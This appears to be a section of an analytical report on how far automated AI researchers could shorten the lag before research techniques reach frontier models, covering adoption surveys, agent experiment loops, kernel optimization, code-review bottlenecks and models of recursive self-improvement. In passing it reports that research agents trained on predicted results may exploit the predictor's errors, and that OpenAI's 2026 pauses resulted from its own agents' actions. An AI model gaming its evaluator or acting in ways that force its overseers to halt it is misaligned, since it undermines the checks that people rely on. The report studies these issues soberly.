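The share of firms that use AI products is a different quantity from these lags. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, based on a U.S. Census Bureau survey, reports that 18 percent of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Firms' answers implied that this share would reach 22 percent within six months. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the 18 percent figure to 32 percent.

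If every firm eventually uses AI, an increase from 18 percent to the expected 22 percent in half a year would correspond to a logistic speed of about 0.5 per year, almost the same as for hybrid corn in Alabama. But the measured share stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Older figures can't establish the trend either, because in November 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its survey question from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

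Other surveys give very different numbers because they count different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) estimates that about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. A firm also counts as a user however little it uses AI, and 57 percent of the firms that had adopted it used it in three or fewer business functions. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that technologies do not follow a logistic curve when their spread is measured by how intensively people use them.

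None of these surveys covers the techniques inside a model, which most customers have no reason to know about. When a developer replaces the model behind its service, its customers start using the new model's techniques without deciding to. A technique can therefore reach a large share of business users within months of publication, even if hardly any additional firms adopt AI in that time.

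## Which parts of the lag could automated researchers shorten?

Automated researchers, AI systems that carry out research tasks, can already reproduce papers, run small experiments and write kernels faster than people. They help less with large test runs, and least with the wait for the next model, which is mostly chip time, safety testing and approval. If they did their share of the work ten times as fast, the 18-month lag in the earlier example might fall to 12.6 months, and even unlimited speed would only bring it to 12. These estimates may be optimistic, because faster coding at software companies has created more work for code reviewers.

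### Finding techniques worth trying

AI agents are systems that can run programs and act on the results. The CORE-Bench test measures how well they can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later. But many papers are published without their code, which makes their results much harder to reproduce.

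Agents can sometimes implement a technique from little more than the paper's text. Simon Willison describes on his blog a developer who gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a 2023 Apple paper on how to run a language model that is too big for a device's main memory by keeping its parameters in flash storage. The agent ran 90 experiments and wrote code that did this for a mixture-of-experts model. The agent clearly shortened the step from paper to working program, but a person had chosen the paper.

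Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. Anthropic had its models suggest a next step at 129 points where its researchers had gone off track in an investigation. A separate model, which was shown how each session ended, picked Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion over the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. At 127 other points, where the researcher had chosen well, it picked the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

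Better judgment would not always have helped either. An agent reading the 2020 translation paper on query-key normalization could hardly have known that the method would stabilize much larger models, and Google's researchers already knew about mixture-of-experts. Anthropic reports that staff who work with its models now have far more ideas than the company can pursue. A laboratory in that position gains little from agents that find more papers unless they can also identify which ideas to skip.

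### Hundreds of small experiments

In early 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a program called autoresearch, in which an AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs it, keeps the change if the result improves, and tries again. Karpathy used it on nanochat, his own code for training a model like GPT-2. According to Schmid's *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found about 20 real improvements. Together they cut the time to reach GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

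Most of the changes corrected settings, such as AdamW's weight decay and the initial parameters. The agent also noticed that nanochat's query-key normalization spread attention too thinly, because nothing multiplied the normalized scores afterwards. The result is impressive because Karpathy had already tuned this code himself.

All the improvements found on a 12-layer model also worked on a 24-layer one. This was a useful check, because an agent that keeps the best of 700 noisy results will keep some that did well by chance. But both models were tiny by frontier standards. An early 24-layer run used $4.33 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, according to the nanochat documentation hosted by Mintlify, and DeepSeek-V3 used about 76,000 times as much.

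The individual gains were also tiny: the 20 improvements together made training 1.12 times as fast, an average of about 0.6 percent each. In the scaling ladder described earlier, detecting even a 2 percent gain took nearly 200 large runs of each design. A frontier laboratory could therefore test the 20 changes at scale only together, and if some of them hurt large models, it might never find out which.

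Karpathy expects a swarm of agents to tune small models and "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales" (Fortune, 2026). He also said that the method suits any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. A small model's loss meets that condition, but a trillion-parameter model's ability to reason over long texts does not, as MiniMax discovered with its kinds of attention that use less compute.

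Results don't always carry over to larger models. Anthropic had agents work on an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000 of computing, but their result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models".

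The computing time needed for experiments rises quickly with model size. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) reports that training a model with 486 million parameters on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 hours on one Nvidia B200 chip. At that size, 700 experiments would take eight chips over five months. The paper also notes that a change that helps one model or training set-up may not help another.

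Researchers can save compute by having a language model predict an experiment's result instead of running the experiment. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* uses such predictions to train research agents. An agent trained this way may learn to exploit the predictor's errors instead of finding real improvements. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) therefore mixes in a small number of real results to correct those errors. A laboratory could use predictions to decide which experiments to run, but starting a frontier training run on predictions alone would be reckless.

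Agents also depend on human discoveries. Prime Intellect logged about 10,000 agent runs on a version of the GPT-2 speed contest where Muon first did well. Its agents were very good at searching for optimizer settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to produce new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. This weakness matters less for shortening adoption lags, because an adopter starts from an existing idea.

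### Kernels and training code

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program and software scores each new version. AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel used in Gemini's training by 23 percent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. Google said that optimizing kernels now took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

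The two percentages imply that the kernel took only about 5 percent of training time. AlphaEvolve greatly shortened one piece of integration but hardly affected the wait, since 1 percent of a three-month run is less than a day.

Anthropic reports larger speed-ups. It asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the size of the gain depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it is not a real-world training speed-up. Frontier code has much less room for improvement. FlashAttention-4 reaches up to 71 percent of a B200 chip's top speed, and when it reaches that speed, no rewrite could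 make it more than about 1.4 times as fast on that chip.

Kernel work suits agents well because checking a kernel takes few resources. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to help more with tasks like this than with new architectures, which take many resources to verify. Moonshot's use of an early version of Kimi K3 to optimize its own kernels fits this expectation.

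Much integration work is messier than writing a kernel. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude took about two hours to find the cause, a single obscure debugging setting, and Anthropic says a person would have needed two to three days. This is one success that the company chose to report, so it is weak evidence of how agents usually perform.

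OpenAI has published broader data on its research staff. By mid-August 2026, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had required someone to step in at least once. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its compute supply had grown too.

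Waiting for human intervention can cancel out much of an agent's speed advantage. Suppose an agent needs 30 minutes of work for a task that takes a person six hours, but has to wait three hours for somebody to answer a question. The task then takes 3.5 hours, which is 1.7 times as fast as a person, although the agent works 12 times as fast.

### The queue for review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before accepting. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

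| | Before the target (early 2025) | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Load per reviewer | 1 | about 2 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company reached its target after ten months, but AI may not have caused all of the increase. The main estimate of AI's effect is a factor of 1.46. The gain from starting to use AI was much smaller in code repositories from before 2022 (about 12 percent, which could be chance) than in newer ones (44 percent). A laboratory that has to fit a technique into an old training system might get only the smaller gain.

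The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The company coped partly by doing more human review but mostly by moving review to automated tools. Human review also became lighter. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent, and reviewers approved many of the rest without comment. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, but Hao He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects.

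A frontier laboratory has more reason to be careful, because an error in training code can waste weeks of computing. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck there. Its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, found no support for the claim that AI review removes the problem of volume. The study can't show that AI review fails, because teams with the longest queues may be the most likely to adopt it.

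The gains from AI also shrink at later stages of software development. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Successive generations of AI tools raised coding activity by a cumulative 40, 140 and 180 percent. According to MIT Sloan, developers with AI started only 50 percent more projects and made 30 percent more releases, and downloads did not rise correspondingly.

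Demirer and colleagues explain this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. A low value means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If $A$ is AI effort, $H$ is human effort and both have equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

Starting from $A = H = 1$, a tenfold increase in AI effort raises output by 26 percent, and so does unlimited AI effort, when both figures are rounded to the nearest percent. Most of these developers were not training language models, so the elasticity at a frontier laboratory could be quite different.

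### Chips, tests and approval

Agents can do the least to shorten the part of the lag when a technique is waiting for the next model to be trained. They can diagnose a crashed run at night, which shortens some interruptions, and write faster kernels, which make each training step slightly shorter. But the steps still have to run in order, on a limited number of chips.

Agents could also write and run many of the safety tests. But people at OpenAI still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, and the company's pauses in 2026 resulted from its own agents' actions. More capable agents may therefore lengthen this stage while shortening the others.

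Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows why this matters if AI systems improve their successors. In his model, a small gain in research ability leads to another gain after a delay of $\tau$, when the next system is ready. If the second gain is larger than the first, even after allowing for research getting harder, improvement feeds on itself. The ratio that decides this is $R$, and however fast the research goes, the growth rate of such gains cannot exceed

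$$\frac{\ln R}{\tau}.$$

With $R = 2$ and a nine-month cycle, a gain can at best double every nine months. Doing more research in each cycle brings the system closer to that limit, but only a shorter cycle raises that limit. Like the earlier delay equation, this is a mathematical model and not a measurement of any laboratory.

### The 18-month example with automated researchers

If a part of the lag takes $t$ months, and automated researchers can do a share $a$ of it $s$ times as fast, its new length is

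$$t\left(1 - a + \frac{a}{s}\right).$$

The shares in the table are invented but roughly follow the evidence. They are high for reading and coding, low for large test runs, and lowest for waiting. For each part of the lag, the last column shows what the whole lag would be if automated researchers could speed up all of that part and the other shares stayed the same.

| Part | Original length (months) | Share $a$ | Length with $s = 10$ | Whole lag if $a = 1$ for this part |
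|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 12.4 |
| Verification | 4 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 10.1 |
| Integration | 3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 11.8 |
| Waiting | 9 | 0.1 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Total | 18 | | 12.6 | |

The total is $12 + 6/s$ months, which happens to match the earlier formula for a laboratory with $s$ times the staff. Most of the saving comes from the first tenfold speedup, and going from 10 to 100 times as fast saves only about another two weeks.

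The automated share of each stage, $a$, matters more than the speed of the automated work. Raising $a$ by 0.1 saves 0.8 months in waiting, 0.4 in verification, 0.3 in integration and 0.2 in diffusion. A laboratory would gain more from automating a little more of its safety testing than from perfecting its search for papers. The right value of $a$ is most disputed for verification, which offers the second-largest saving.

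The formula leaves out queues. Suppose a laboratory can run large tests on four techniques a month, and three a month are ready for testing. If agents double the supply to six, the backlog grows by two a month. After a year, 24 techniques are waiting, and a new one has to wait six months for its turn. Adding that wait to the 12.6 months gives a lag of 18.6 months, slightly longer than the lag without any automation.

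A sensible laboratory would test the most promising techniques first and drop many of the others, so the techniques it adopted would wait much less than six months. This works only if small experiments can identify the promising ones.

### Is experiment compute the limit?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought argued in March 2025 that automated researchers could work around a shortage of compute, for example by running smaller experiments. Each gain in training efficiency also reduces the compute the next experiment needs. Karpathy's results give their argument limited support.

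Others think that the supply of compute for experiments will limit research however many automated researchers there are. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides final training runs. This figure shows that experiments use a lot of compute, but not how much they need, since a company with plenty of chips may run larger experiments than necessary.

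Running the agents also takes compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If that share keeps growing, agents will increasingly compete for chips with the experiments they propose.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace experiment compute, using changes in their relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Ideally, researchers would test this by randomly varying how much staff and compute research teams get, but that would be expensive. It would be much cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

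The historical evidence is also ambiguous. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that some of the most valuable past improvements help mainly in large models, which suggests that small experiments would miss them. But laboratories were increasing their compute during that period, so they had good reason to look for techniques that would use it. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have found other improvements that work at small scale.

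Cunningham and colleagues ask a broader question: is the feedback from better AI to faster research strong enough to sustain itself if staff and compute stop growing? In their model it is if

$$\underbrace{1}_{\text{return to research}} \times \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{research gain per point}} \times \underbrace{6.5}_{\text{capability gain}} > 1.$$

The first factor is 1 because training efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last factor is how many points the Epoch Capabilities Index rises when effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.7. So $\varepsilon$ has to exceed about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make research about 15 percent more productive.

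They estimate the actual figure at 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive over roughly the time between the two models' releases. Since $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$, that is 9 percent per point. A rate of 15 percent would have made them about nine times as productive.

The 9 percent figure is probably too high, because it relies on people's estimates of their own productivity and because staff time is only one input to research. But it is an average, and the effect seems to be growing. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is too weak to sustain itself now, but they do not rule out that it could soon become strong enough.

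Burtsev's model gives a reason why faster diffusion between laboratories could matter more to the field as a whole than the 2 months in the example suggest. Suppose each unit of improvement at one of two laboratories leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain an acceleration alone, but the two together could, because each unit leads to 1.1 further units in total.

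### What each view implies for measured lags

None of these authors forecasts adoption lags, but their views imply different patterns.

If Eth and Davidson are right, lags should shorten even for new architectures and optimizers, which currently need large tests. Developers would also rely on smaller tests relative to the final run. DeepSeek's largest published test of 8-bit training used 4 percent as much compute as the final DeepSeek-V3 run. If such percentages fell at several laboratories without more runs failing, that would be good evidence for Eth and Davidson's view.

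If compute for experiments is the limit, automated researchers should shorten the lag more for some techniques than for others. Exact kernels would reach frontier models faster and faster, because they need only a few hours of testing. New kinds of attention or normalization would take about as long as before, and their lag would shorten mainly when laboratories got more chips.

If the feedback is real but too weak to sustain itself, lags could still fall for several years while companies add chips and better agents. The weakness would become visible once compute and staff stopped growing, because progress would then slow and each generation of agents would shorten the lag by less than the one before. That growth may never pause. Even if it did, lags alone could not show whether the feedback sustains itself, because a laboratory can adopt each technique sooner while finding fewer worth adopting.
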